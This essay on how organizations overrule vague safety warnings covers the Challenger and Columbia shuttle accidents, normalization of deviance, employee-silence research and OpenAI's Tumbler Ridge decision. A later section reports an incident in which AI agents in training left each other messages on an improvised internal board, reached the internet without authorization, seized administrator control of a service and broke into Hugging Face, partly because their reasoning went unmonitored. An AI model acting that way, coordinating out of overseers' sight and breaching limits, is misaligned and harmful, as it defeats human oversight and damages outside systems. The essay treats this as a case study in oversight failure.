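Both sides may be describing the evening accurately, because the burden of proof could have shifted without NASA's managers behaving any differently. In an ordinary review, NASA asked hard questions about a contractor's claim to be ready, and a contractor who couldn't answer them had to wait. On 27 January Thiokol claimed that it was not ready, so when the managers asked the same sort of hard questions, failing to answer them meant having to fly. Managers who pride themselves on challenging every claim can easily shift the burden this way, because it feels to them like their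 usual rigor.

The burden of proof was probably not the only reason Thiokol gave way. The Rogers Commission found that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer". But Mason said that Hardy's and Mulloy's remarks had made little difference to his own thinking.

### The argument for launching

The argument that won that night had two premises and a conclusion:

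1. No data show that cold makes the seals more likely to fail.
2. Without such data, there is no ground for delay.
3. So the launch should go ahead.

The first premise is true if "show" means "prove", and false if it means "give some evidence". McDonald told the Rogers Commission that the data were not totally conclusive, but that some of them indicated "things going in the wrong direction".

Robison and colleagues describe a simple experiment from early 1985 that supplied some of the evidence. Thompson squeezed an O-ring between two metal plates, moved the plates slightly apart, and timed how long the ring took to spring back and touch both of them again. At 100°F it never lost contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F for more than ten minutes. In a launch, the rings had to seal within a fraction of a second. The soot also suggested that the rings sealed less well in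 the cold. On the 53°F flight it was jet black and covered arcs of 80 and 110 degrees around two joints. On the 75°F flight it was light gray and covered an arc of only 30 to 40 degrees.

But some evidence supported NASA. Thiokol had fired four boosters on the ground with the rings between 47°F and 50°F, and the seals had held. Robison and colleagues think these tests strained the joints more than a flight would. In two smaller tests at 30°F, a ring had sealed quickly enough, though Mulloy acknowledged that they had used a special device instead of a real joint.

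In 1989, three statisticians published an analysis of how heat damage to the O-rings varied with temperature, using data from 23 launches before the accident. They found strong evidence that cold made damage more likely. They estimated that the probability of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F, their figure for the launch temperature, and would have been about 2% if NASA had waited until it was 60°F. On these figures, waiting would have cut the risk by 11 percentage points, so it was worthwhile unless the delay would have been more than about a ninth as bad as losing the shuttle and its crew.

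The 13% estimate is uncertain because 31°F is 22 degrees colder than the rings had been on any earlier flight. The statisticians had to assume that the pattern at higher temperatures continued down to 31°F. The engineers were worried about the same gap in the data.

The second premise assumes that launching was the default, which is what Thiokol and NASA should have been arguing about. The data did not show that the joint would work at 30°F either. Mulloy testified that the coldest test he knew of for the complete seal, including its layer of putty, was at 40°F. This lack of data was a reason to wait if Thiokol had to show that the booster was ready, but a reason to launch if it had to show that the booster would fail.

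In Mulloy's defense, every flight program has to go beyond its experience at some point. The January 1985 flight had been colder than any before it. The 53°F limit was just the lowest temperature flown so far, and nobody claimed that the rings changed suddenly at that temperature. Mulloy was entitled to ask whether the system needed 53°F to fly.

McDonald could see why NASA questioned the 53°F limit, but not why it would accept a recommendation to fly below 40°F, the bottom of the range for which he understood the motor was qualified. Thiokol's limit may have been wrong, but that was no reason to launch well below both limits. A delay might also have been short. According to the commission's chronology, Thiokol's first suggestion that afternoon was to wait until noon or later the next day.

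### Whether a better chart would have stopped the launch

Boisjoly's concern was much more articulate than that of GPT-4o's testers. He could say which part would fail and how, and mainly lacked an estimate of how likely the failure was. The statistician Edward Tufte argued in *Visual Explanations* that the engineers could have won the argument if they had presented their evidence better.

Tufte pointed out that none of the 13 charts Thiokol prepared for the call compared temperature with O-ring damage across all the flights. The charts gave temperatures for only two flights and left out the flights without damage, which Tufte thought were essential for seeing the pattern. The engineers concentrated on two flights with soot, one cold and one warm, which made it easy for NASA to reply that temperature was not the cause. Tufte drew a scatterplot in which damage rose as temperature fell, and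 wrote that with such a chart "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather".

Robison and colleagues wrote their paper in reply to Tufte. Boisjoly co-wrote it, so he was defending his own conduct, but several of its points are easy to check. The engineers could not have drawn Tufte's chart because they did not have the temperatures. They had calculated how cold the rings were on only two flights. In September 1985, Boisjoly had included launch temperatures in a list of data the engineers needed, but they received none of it.

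Tufte's chart also seems to mix air temperatures with O-ring temperatures, which can differ. On the January 1985 flight the air was 64°F, but the rings were still 53°F after several cold days. Tufte scored each flight by its total damage, whereas the engineers mainly feared that a ring would not seal at all.

The paper adds that the engineers argued that nobody understood the problem and that it was reckless to fly in conditions so far outside their experience. They were not trying to prove that cold caused the damage. The paper concedes that they could have presented their argument better.

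The reply is convincing about what the engineers knew, but Tufte was right that the flight records contained a strong warning, which the statisticians found using data from before the accident. NASA and Thiokol could have done the same analysis in 1985 if they had collected the temperatures. The engineers could not do it in an evening without that data. It is unreasonable to place the burden of proof on people who lack the time or data to meet it, especially if they have already asked for the data.

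Also, the chart probably would not have been enough. A scatterplot of damage on flights that all came home safely could have shown that the risk was rising, but it couldn't have proved that the next flight would fail. If NASA's managers wanted anything close to the absolute proof that Lund described, they could have rejected the chart as inconclusive too. It might have had more effect on the people above them. Gene Thomas, the launch director, testified after the accident that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F limit, though by then it was easy to be sure.

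### The requests for images of Columbia's wing

Seventeen years later, NASA's managers put engineers in a similar position. About 82 seconds after the shuttle Columbia took off in January 2003, a piece of foam came off its external fuel tank and hit the underside of the left wing. The foam was 21 to 27 inches long and was moving at over 400 miles per hour relative to the shuttle, according to a NASA case study (2013). Foam had hit shuttles before without destroying one, but this piece was large, and some engineers wanted pictures of the wing while Columbia was in orbit.

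NASA could have asked the military to take images of Columbia. According to the accident board's account, carried by Spaceflight Now, NASA engineers or managers made three separate requests for images, and there were at least eight missed opportunities to find out about the damage. No images were taken. Furniss reported that Hal Gehman, who chaired the board, told Congress that bureaucracy had also prevented NASA from accepting a government mapping agency's offer of images. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven.

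The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe before managers would get the images, although the usual rule required proof that it was safe. This was even less reasonable than the demand on Thiokol's engineers, because the Columbia engineers needed the images to find out whether the wing was damaged.

Managers can avoid this trap by requiring less evidence to investigate a concern than to act on it. NASA's managers could reasonably have asked for strong evidence before changing Columbia's mission, which would have been a major step. Taking a picture was a much smaller step, so a plausible worry should have been enough.

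It is worth looking for damage even if a manager doubts that anything can be done about it. Gehman said it was unknown whether images would have changed the outcome. That uncertainty was a reason to work out what the options were, which the engineers could not do properly without knowing how bad the damage was.

An AI lab would make the same mistake if it asked a worried tester for a full threat model before allowing the test that could supply one. Running even a rough version of its unfinished sycophancy test would have been a small step for OpenAI compared with cancelling the GPT-4o update.

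### The Tumbler Ridge decision

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Decoder, but management decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account instead. In February 2026, according to the authorities, the same user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Two were members of the attacker's family, and the other six were students and a teacher at a school.

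The default in this case was not to call the police, so the employees who wanted to call them had the burden of proof, and the standard was high. According to The Independent, OpenAI said it referred users to the police only when there was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met this threshold.

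OpenAI had some good reasons to set a high standard for reporting users to the police. Its users expect privacy, and most people who write about violence never hurt anyone. The company said that frequent referrals could distress young people by leading to unannounced police visits, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a post by Edelson, the law firm that represents victims and their families. If OpenAI had wrongly reported one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users (an invented rate), it would have sent the police to 5,000 harmless people.

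O'Leary's letter says that OpenAI had since loosened its criteria, with help from experts in mental health, behavior and law enforcement. The new criteria allow for the possibility that a user is about to commit violence without having discussed the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. Mental health and behavioral experts now help to assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025, which it did not refer under the old ones.

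That doesn't prove the new standard is better. OpenAI reached this view of the account after the attack, when the conversations were hard to see as anything but a warning. OpenAI also didn't disclose in the letter how many other users it would report under the new criteria, or how many of them would be harmless. Without those numbers, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the new criteria strike a better balance or are just broad enough to include the case that went wrong.

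According to The Logic, the company made other changes under pressure from Canadian ministers, who had summoned its representatives and threatened to change the law. It promised direct contacts with the Canadian police and regular reviews of its automated systems' thresholds. It also promised to get better at detecting banned users who return, because the attacker had opened a second account that OpenAI did not discover until after the shooting.

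Who made the decision, and why, is still disputed. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that 30 people who were present at the attack sued OpenAI in September 2026. They allege that its investigators found a credible threat and recommended calling the police, but that the team responsible for public relations overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that the head of that team was not involved in the decision and that public relations played no part in it. If the plaintiffs are right, the written standard may have mattered less in the decision than the company's reputation.

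British Columbia's government has also sued OpenAI, claiming that a single phone call to the police could have prevented the attack (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026). More evidence may come out, although OpenAI is resisting some requests for it. In October it asked a court to review an order to give documents to the province's privacy commissioner (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

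This case differs from a worry about a model. The employees could say what they feared a particular person might do, and they could show their managers the conversations. A tester who thinks a model is slightly off may have nothing so definite to point to. A mistaken report to the police also harms the user in a way that an apology can't undo, while a mistaken hold on a model mostly loses the lab some time and money. It therefore makes sense to ask for stronger evidence before calling the police than before delaying a launch.

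But OpenAI's old threshold, like NASA's questions to Boisjoly, was hardest to satisfy when the people who were worried had incomplete information. A user may never tell a chatbot when or where an attack will happen, just as Boisjoly could not calculate a probability from two flights.

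## Normalization of deviance: how a warning becomes routine

By the night of the Challenger teleconference, O-ring damage seems to have stopped alarming most people who worked on the shuttle. Boosters had been coming back with burned or sooty rings for more than four years, and each time NASA had flown again. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to accept departures from its own expectations because nothing bad has followed. Vaughan writes in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* that behavior outsiders see as deviant "can become normal and acceptable to people inside the organisation".

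Normalization of deviance makes inarticulate concerns easier to overrule because it changes what people compare a problem with. An engineer who says burned rings seem wrong is comparing them with a design in which rings never burn. Colleagues who have accepted burned rings on earlier flights compare the new damage with the old and see nothing unusual.

### The repeating sequence

Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, describes how she found the pattern. She went through records in the US National Archives, including transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators, and reconstructed NASA's decisions about the boosters from 1977 to 1985 in order. The same five steps kept recurring:

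1. A test or flight produces a signal of possible danger, such as damage to a part.
2. The organization formally recognizes that the risk may be higher than it thought.
3. Engineers review the evidence.
4. The organization formally accepts the risk.
5. The shuttle flies again.

The first decision to accept damage set a numerical limit on tolerable damage, and a safe flight turned that limit into a precedent. The limit could then rise a long way without anyone deciding to raise it, because each review compared new damage with damage already accepted. Vaughan calls the result "an incremental descent into poor judgment".

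### O-ring damage before 1986

According to the Rogers Commission, neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. The first bad sign came in 1977, four years before the shuttle flew, when a test that filled a booster case with high-pressure water showed that the joints opened slightly instead of closing tighter. Thiokol did not think this would cause significant problems, but engineers at NASA's Marshall center disagreed. One of them, Leon Ray, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". In January 1979 he drafted a memo calling Thiokol's position on the joint "completely unacceptable", and the commission found no reply to it.

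The first damage in flight came in November 1981, on the shuttle's second mission. Hot gas burned 0.053 inches into one ring, the deepest burn ever found on a primary ring in that type of joint. Thiokol suspected small holes in the putty that shielded the ring from heat, and began testing how workers applied it. Of the next seven flights, only one showed any sign of heat on the rings, though one pair of boosters sank before anyone could inspect them.

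In December 1982 NASA moved the joint into its most serious category, for parts whose failure could by itself destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. Tests had shown that the second ring might not work as a backup once pressure had built up inside the booster. The program's rules required a backup, so the joint needed a waiver, a signed exception. Michael Weeks, a senior official at NASA headquarters, approved it a week before the next launch. He later told the commission that people in the program had thought of the boosters as "probably one of the least worrisome things".

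In early 1984, NASA went through the whole sequence in about two months. After a flight that February, engineers found a burned ring in each booster. Thiokol filed a problem report, and Marshall opened a record in its tracking system. Thiokol calculated that gas could burn no more than 0.090 inches into a ring, and a laboratory test suggested that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. Marshall therefore recorded the damage as "not a constraint to future launches". On 30 March NASA's highest-level review accepted "the possibility of some O-ring erosion". The shuttle flew a week later and came back with another burned ring.

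The calculation was legitimate engineering, though it left a margin of only five thousandths of an inch. But the engineers had begun to ask how much burning a ring could survive before anyone had established why the rings were burning or how to stop it.

At one of the reviews that March, George Morefield, chief engineer of another booster contractor, raised a doubt without quantifying it. Morefield compared the joint with a similar one on the Titan rocket, which had flown more than a thousand joints without a failure. In a memo the next day, Morefield acknowledged Thiokol's evidence that enough of the ring would remain to do its job, but wrote that "some concern remains" and that the shuttle's joint seemed more likely to fail than Titan's. Morefield asked NASA only to set up a panel to study the putty, not to stop flying. In April, NASA's deputy administrator ordered a formal review of the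 joints. Thiokol sent a plan in May 1984 but did not complete its response until August 1985, and the shuttle flew eight more times in between.

Damage became common during this period. The commission's list of flights shows burns, soot or signs of heat at the O-rings on 2 of the first 9 missions and on 12 of the next 15. The leak test before each launch was probably part of the cause. Technicians forced air into the joints, and in early 1984 NASA raised the pressure. Engineers at Marshall and Thiokol came to think the air was blowing holes in the putty that let hot gas reach the rings.

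On a cold shuttle flight in January 1985, gas got past a primary O-ring and heated the backup. The Rogers Commission concluded that as the damage mounted, NASA and Thiokol increased the amount they considered acceptable.

Richard Feynman compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, because NASA seemed to treat each safe flight as proof that the next would be safe. Vaughan disagrees, and points out that the engineers relied on analysis as well as past success. But past success was weaker evidence than it looked. If the chance of losing a shuttle had been 4% on every flight, NASA would still have had a 38% chance of completing its first 24 flights without a loss, compared with 79% if the risk had been 1%. The safe record was therefore only about twice as likely at the lower risk as at the higher one.

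### Why the signals looked harmless

In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why people on the shuttle program missed a danger that seems obvious now. Some signals were mixed, because flights with little or no damage followed a damaged one. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan recalls that engineers would work out what had gone wrong and fix it. When the next shuttle came back in good condition, they had some reason to think the fix had worked.

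Other signals were weak because the circumstances behind them seemed unlikely to recur. The January 1985 flight may have seemed like one of these, since it followed several unusually cold days. Later, damage was so frequent that it became routine, and engineers took it as a sign that the joint was behaving as they had predicted.

NASA's official language also made warnings sound routine. The agency ranked the possible failures of the shuttle's 60,000 parts by seriousness, and more than 700 parts were in the same category as the booster joints. "Catastrophe" was one of the official terms. When Roger Boisjoly warned of a catastrophe in a 1985 memo, Vaughan argues, his readers took the word as the standard description of what would happen if that part failed. Staff talked about having "a bad day" when they wanted to tell each other they were really worried.

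This reading may underestimate what Boisjoly was trying to do, since he wanted the joint fixed. But it suggests that an articulate warning can still have no effect if its readers have seen the same words in hundreds of other documents. A NASA manager might have learned more from an engineer's vague remark about a bad day than from a form containing the word "catastrophe".

### Structural secrecy

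Several groups had the job of catching mistakes by the engineers who worked on the boosters. Vaughan attributes their failure to structural secrecy, in which the way an organization divides up its work hides the seriousness of a problem from the people who oversee it. This can happen without anyone concealing anything, because overseers depend on specialists for their information and usually get the specialists' conclusion along with it.

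Before each launch, NASA held a four-level Flight Readiness Review. At the lowest level, engineers argued for a whole day over thick packages of charts. By the top level, the case had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes and no longer included the ambiguities and contradictory data. In a two-page summary, a margin of safety in inches is easier to keep than a remark like Morefield's that "some concern remains."

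Some information did not get through at all. Nobody mentioned the burned ring from the second flight at the top-level review before the third. The documents Thiokol and Marshall used to track the damage still described the joint as having a backup long after NASA had decided it couldn't rely on one. An outside safety panel was more independent, but it rarely inspected the program and learned about a problem only if NASA's engineers had already classified it as serious.

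The Rogers Commission instead found that the officials who decided to launch Challenger did not know the recent history of O-ring trouble, and it put much of the blame on managers who failed to report problems to their superiors. Vaughan replies that everyone at NASA knew about the damage, and she attributes the decision to how they understood the risk. Her explanation fits the years before the accident well, when the top-level review heard about burned rings and approved the next flight anyway. It is less convincing for the final night, when some managers knew that Thiokol's engineers had objected and did not tell the most senior officials.

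### Foam strikes on Columbia

The space shuttle's designers did not expect foam from the fuel tank to hit the shuttle. Foam hit it on many flights, and after each safe return NASA's engineers and managers became more confident that it was not a threat. "We were comfortable with it," the shuttle program manager, Ron Dittemore, said a few days after Columbia broke up in 2003. He held up a piece of foam about as large as the one that had hit the wing and said he doubted that foam had caused the accident.

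After Challenger, the managers responsible for the decision to launch moved to other jobs or retired early, and engineers gained access to every level of the readiness review. NASA also set up a safety office at headquarters, but it had no direct authority over safety staff at the space centers, who were funded by the activities they were supposed to oversee. Replacing managers did not stop the sequence from recurring with a different part of the shuttle.

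The Columbia Accident Investigation Board systematically compared the Challenger and Columbia accidents and found few differences in their organizational causes. That supports Vaughan's theory, but it is not an independent test, because Vaughan worked on the board's staff and the board used her Challenger research for the comparison.

### Misconduct, practical drift and complacency

In the thirteenth month of her research, Vaughan examined the three most controversial alleged violations of safety rules and found that in each case people had followed NASA's rules. She had begun with the view, encouraged by press coverage of the Rogers Commission's report, that NASA's managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule.

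In 1985, after a flight with extensive O-ring damage, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, and the project manager waived it before every remaining flight that year. This angered members of the commission, who mistakenly thought that waiving the constraint meant ignoring it. At NASA, a constraint meant that a part needed an extra review before launch, and a waiver was the signed document that completed the review. Vaughan concluded that conformity had caused the disaster, and that it was a mistake rather than misconduct.

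When Vaughan sent her draft to the people she had interviewed, only Boisjoly objected, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets." He had a point, because he and several colleagues worked in the same culture as everyone else and still argued against the launch, so the culture made the risk easier to accept but did not force anyone to accept it.

Practical drift is a different process, in which everyday practice gradually moves away from written procedure. The term comes from Scott Snook's study of how American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over Iraq in 1994. *Rasmussen and practical drift* explains that procedures for complex work are always incomplete, so front-line staff sometimes have to depart from them. An auditor can find practical drift by comparing what people do with what the manual requires. The same auditor might have found little wrong with NASA's handling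 of the O-rings, because NASA had a signed document for each exception.

NASA's engineers measured the damage, tested the putty and argued for years about how far the joint opened, so they were not simply complacent. The booster engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had earlier caused a two-month delay. NASA also stopped flying when it found a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, but it kept flying with ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Telling such engineers to be more vigilant would probably not help much, because they were already examining the damage and needed a different standard to compare it with.

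### The objection from hindsight

The main objection to Vaughan's concept is that every complex machine has anomalies, and people can tell only in hindsight which one was going to be fatal. Every shuttle mission had anomalies on many parts. Feynman was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on the booster charts, but Vaughan found them on charts for other parts of the shuttle too. NASA had decided before the first flight that some risk would always remain and that engineers had to judge whether it was acceptable. If NASA had stopped for every unexplained fault, the shuttle might never have flown.

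Vaughan accepts much of this and argues that hindsight distorted the official investigation. The commission's investigators were looking for bad decisions, so they pulled the charts for the boosters and not for other parts. Of the 15 working engineers who joined the teleconference, the commission called as witnesses only the 7 who had opposed the launch. Others had favored it, though none of them spoke up for it in Thiokol's private discussion.

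But some reasons to worry about the O-rings did not depend on hindsight. The design allowed for no damage. NASA had documented since 1982 that a failed seal could kill the crew, and damage had gone from occasional to usual. At any review after that, someone could have asked whether NASA would have accepted the current damage before the first flight, and the answer would clearly have been no.

That question might not have singled out the O-rings, because other parts may also have performed worse than designed without ever causing an accident. To find out how reliable the question is, someone would have to count how many of the 700 or so parts in the most serious category had a similar history. If only a few did, NASA could have stopped to fix them all, but if hundreds did, the question would have been little help in deciding what to fix first.

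### Rehberger on AI products

Some writers now apply Vaughan's term to AI. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes an essay by Johann Rehberger, who is concerned about attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read. Rehberger argues that companies treat the output of AI models as reliable when it isn't, and let it trigger actions with real consequences. Usually nothing goes wrong, so they gradually relax or abandon human oversight, reasoning that "it worked last time" and mistaking the absence of a successful attack for good security.

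This fits part of Vaughan's definition, since people are treating a run of good luck as evidence of safety. The rest fits less well because, in Vaughan's sequence, a group departs from its own expectations, notices the departure, reviews the evidence and formally accepts the risk. Rehberger describes a departure from what security experts expect, and some of these companies may never have expected anything better from their products. Skipping human oversight is closer to complacency, or to practical drift if a written procedure requires the oversight.

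A company would fit the definition more closely if it first required a person to approve every risky action, recorded and analyzed some near misses, and then formally dropped the requirement because none had caused harm. Rehberger's warning may well be correct, but he uses the term more loosely than Vaughan does.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had several warnings before its models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Most of what is known about them comes from a technical report and a shorter post that OpenAI published on 26 August. Two outside research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Nobody outside the company has published a similar investigation of the earlier weeks.

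In May, AI agents in training began leaving each other messages on an internal service that OpenAI had provided for a different purpose. Late that month, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board, as well as cases of unauthorized internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know about the message board. This looks like structural secrecy, because one part of the company had seen something significant that another part needed to know about. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whom the team told, or whether anyone reviewed what it had seen and decided it was harmless. If someone did decide that, the decision was also a first step toward normalization.

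On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity. Responders traced it to a test of the models' hacking ability, in which agents were using the message board and trying to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. (Under a rule that OpenAI has since adopted, responders to the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.)

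This warning comes closest to Vaughan's sequence. People investigated a signal, judged the risk acceptable, and let the test continue. The signal may have looked routine, since a test of hacking ability is bound to produce activity that resembles hacking. But normalization requires repetition, with each acceptance becoming the standard for the next. This one decision by on-call staff is at most the first round, and there is no public evidence that they relied on an earlier case.

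It is also hard to judge from outside whether their decision was reasonable at the time. OpenAI describes cheating by models as a long-standing problem and reports that it has fixed the vast majority of the cases it has found. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their own models had also hacked real systems during testing. If OpenAI's staff saw many such alerts and nearly all were harmless, the decision of 27 June is easier to understand, but OpenAI has not published how many there were. Its two documents also differ on how serious the mistake was. In the technical report, OpenAI concedes that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while in the post it concedes that they "should have".

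Late on 4 July the agents' activity crashed the internal service. The next day responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, closed the weaknesses they had found and rebuilt it. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and by the following day agents had reached the internet again. The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

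OpenAI did not accept the break-in as normal, so the restart was not normalization in Vaughan's sense. OpenAI tried to fix the problem, much as Thiokol worked on the putty after the first burned ring. Both fixes dealt with the immediate fault but left a larger question open. Thiokol had not explained why the joint opened under pressure, and OpenAI had not explained why agents that were supposed to work separately were cooperating to get around restrictions.

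Structural secrecy explains more of this failure. Responders had identified the message board on 27 June, yet eight days later the leaders in charge of the response did not know it existed. They saw a security fault in one service. If they had known about the board and the observations in May, they might have recognized a pattern in the models' behavior and kept the tests on hold longer. Pressure to finish the tests may have contributed to the quick restart, but OpenAI hasn't explained the timing.

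Deadline pressure is much clearer in another case. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes emails that two employees sent to top executives months before the incident. The employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no new security measures. OpenAI responded that it is committed to safety and to acting promptly on the problems people report, according to the Straits Times (2026), which carried the same report.

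Structural secrecy can't explain this outcome, because the warning reached the top of the company. Normalization doesn't fit well either, since there is no report that the executives argued that anyone had reviewed the monitoring and found it good enough. Vaughan thinks the schedule mostly influenced decisions at NASA in the background, because engineers and managers both took for granted that they had to balance safety against cost and time. OpenAI's executives apparently gave the schedule as their reason. That is closer to the account of NASA that Vaughan rejected, in which managers knowingly put the schedule first.

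The Times had seen the messages but quoted little from them and dated them only to "months before" the incident, so they may have been about different tests from the ones that went wrong.

Even so, the employees' concern was fairly specific, naming the models, the stage of development and the safeguard they thought was inadequate. OpenAI later confirmed that it had not monitored the models' reasoning during the tests involved in the incident, although it did so on many training runs. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face, though it had improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident.

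The executives therefore can't have turned the employees down for being unable to say what was wrong. The employees may not have predicted that the models would attack another company, but nobody needed that prediction to check whether the monitors were on.

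## Why managers discount concerns that come without data or a solution

The OpenAI employees who emailed executives about monitoring could name the safeguard that worried them, but someone with a vaguer worry may never send the email. Researchers who study employee voice (raising problems or suggestions at work with people who can act on them) have found that many people believe they need evidence or a solution before they speak.

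### The unspoken rule about data and solutions

Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, ran four studies of the beliefs that people take for granted about when speaking up at work is risky or inappropriate. In the first, they interviewed staff at one large corporation to identify these beliefs. Edmondson writes in HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety* that it was a multinational high-tech company, and that they interviewed more than 230 people from all its levels, regions and functions. In the second study, they used a survey to check how widely people held these beliefs. In the last two, they wrote questionnaires to measure five of the beliefs, and found that people's answers helped explain their silence at work even after controlling for other known causes.

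Agility Visual's *Speaking upward is referred to as “voice”* lists the five beliefs with sample wording. In paraphrase, they are:

- People who helped to create a process will take offense if someone suggests changing it.
- You need solid data or a solution before you speak up.
- Raising a problem in front of your boss's superiors makes your boss look bad.
- You shouldn't embarrass your boss in front of a group by speaking up without warning.
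- Going along quietly is better for your career.

One questionnaire item for the second belief reads, "Unless you have clear solutions, you shouldn't speak up about problems." Someone who cannot say what would fail can hardly propose a fix, so anyone who holds this belief will keep an inarticulate concern to themselves.

Requiring data or a solution makes some sense in ordinary office work. A colleague who has worked out a solution has probably understood the problem, and a slow purchasing process does little harm while someone spends a month collecting figures. The requirement makes less sense a few days before a launch, when the data may not arrive until after the harm has happened.

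People who follow the rule may not feel afraid. Detert and Edmondson found that people who are reluctant to speak sometimes feel that speaking would be out of place, according to Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*. A tester who thinks it is unprofessional to raise a half-formed worry may therefore stay quiet even if a manager promises not to punish anyone. The manager would have to tell the tester that half-formed worries are welcome.

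These beliefs may also be hard for one employer to change. *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work*, a doctoral dissertation (Glassenberg, 2012), found that they helped explain why people held back in four organizations, but that people on the same team were no more likely to share them than people on different teams. This suggests that people bring the beliefs from earlier experience of authority. In another of Glassenberg's studies, which used written scenarios, the beliefs did not predict whether people would speak up, though Glassenberg concluded that the scenarios had instead measured willingness to help someone.

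### How often people keep quiet

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees in industries such as consulting, finance and pharmaceuticals. Thirty-four (85%) said they had at least once felt unable to tell their bosses about an issue they thought was important. Only about half felt generally comfortable speaking up. Some could talk about a specific task or project but not about wider problems in the organization.

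The interviewees' most common fear was getting a reputation as a troublemaker or complainer (30%), followed by damaging relationships they relied on (27.5%). A quarter thought speaking up would make no difference, and 22.5% feared punishment, such as losing their job or a promotion. About a third gave their own inexperience or low rank as a reason for not speaking up.

The 85% figure is a poor guide to how common silence is in general. The researchers recruited volunteers from four part-time MBA classes at one university and told them what the study was about, so people who had kept silent at work may have been more likely to sign up. Keeping silent once in a whole job was also enough to be counted. The reasons people gave for their silence are more useful than the percentages, and later work supports one of them. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes a laboratory experiment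 and two surveys, one of healthcare workers, in which feeling powerless played a key role in silence.

The silence of junior staff may do more harm than their inexperience suggests. The newer nurses in the American hospital study were only somewhat less accurate than their colleagues. Newcomers also haven't yet grown used to problems that longer-serving staff accept.

Someone with an inarticulate concern has good reason to fear becoming known as a complainer. Milliken and colleagues argue that once people label a colleague a complainer, they interpret whatever that colleague does next in light of the label. Most of the Flemish doctors' alarms were false. A tester with a similar record would still give managers valuable information, but would probably look to them like someone who worries about everything.

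Silence can also distort what managers learn about vague concerns. Suppose that in a year a lab's careful testers have 20 vague worries, half of them about real faults, but mention only 4, of which 2 are right. Meanwhile, a few colleagues who object to everything raise 16 worries, of which 1 is right by luck. The managers hear 20 worries and find that 3 were justified, or 15%. They may reasonably conclude that vague worries are seldom worth much, although the careful testers' worries were right half the time. If managers then become more dismissive, the careful testers have even less reason to speak. (These numbers are invented, and managers who kept track of who had raised each worry could avoid the mistake.)

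### How managers judge people who challenge them

Managers' reactions give staff some reason to be cautious about speaking up. In *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up*, Burris (2012) compared speaking up to change accepted practice ("challenging voice") with speaking up to defend it ("supportive voice"). The Institute for Public Relations summarizes Burris's three studies in *Upward Communication*.

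The first study used data from 281 store managers and their supervisors in 281 restaurants. People who spoke up in support of existing practice got better performance ratings, and people who challenged it got worse ones. Because weaker performers might complain more, the second study had 45 MBA students and working professionals play a manager and read about an employee who either challenged or supported existing practice. They rated the challenger as less loyal, more threatening and a worse performer, and were less willing to adopt the challenger's ideas. In the third, 51 teams of four undergraduates planned how to supply a new music department in a chain of bookstores. Team leaders again gave challengers lower ratings and endorsed fewer of their suggestions.

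Research has found that managers generally think better of employees who offer ideas for change, but the way someone presents the idea seems to matter. *Effects of message, source, and context on evaluations of employee voice behavior* (Whiting et al., 2012) tested this in three laboratory studies. The studies varied whether the speaker recommended a solution, whether the message was positive or negative, how expert and trustworthy the speaker was, when the speaker raised the issue, and whether the organization encouraged speaking up. Speakers tended to get better evaluations when they offered a solution. The researchers also examined whether people judged such speakers differently because they liked them more, thought their motives were better, or found the message more constructive.

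An inarticulate concern about a launch challenges a plan that other people have worked on for months, and it comes without a solution that might make the challenge seem constructive. "Don't launch yet" is a kind of proposal, but a manager may hear it as a request to give something up for an unknown benefit.

Managers may still resist a concern that comes with a solution. Thiokol's engineers proposed a 53°F limit to NASA, and NASA's managers attacked the number. If the engineers had said only that nobody understood how the joint behaved in the cold, Mulloy would have had no limit to argue with, but he might have complained that they had no recommendation.

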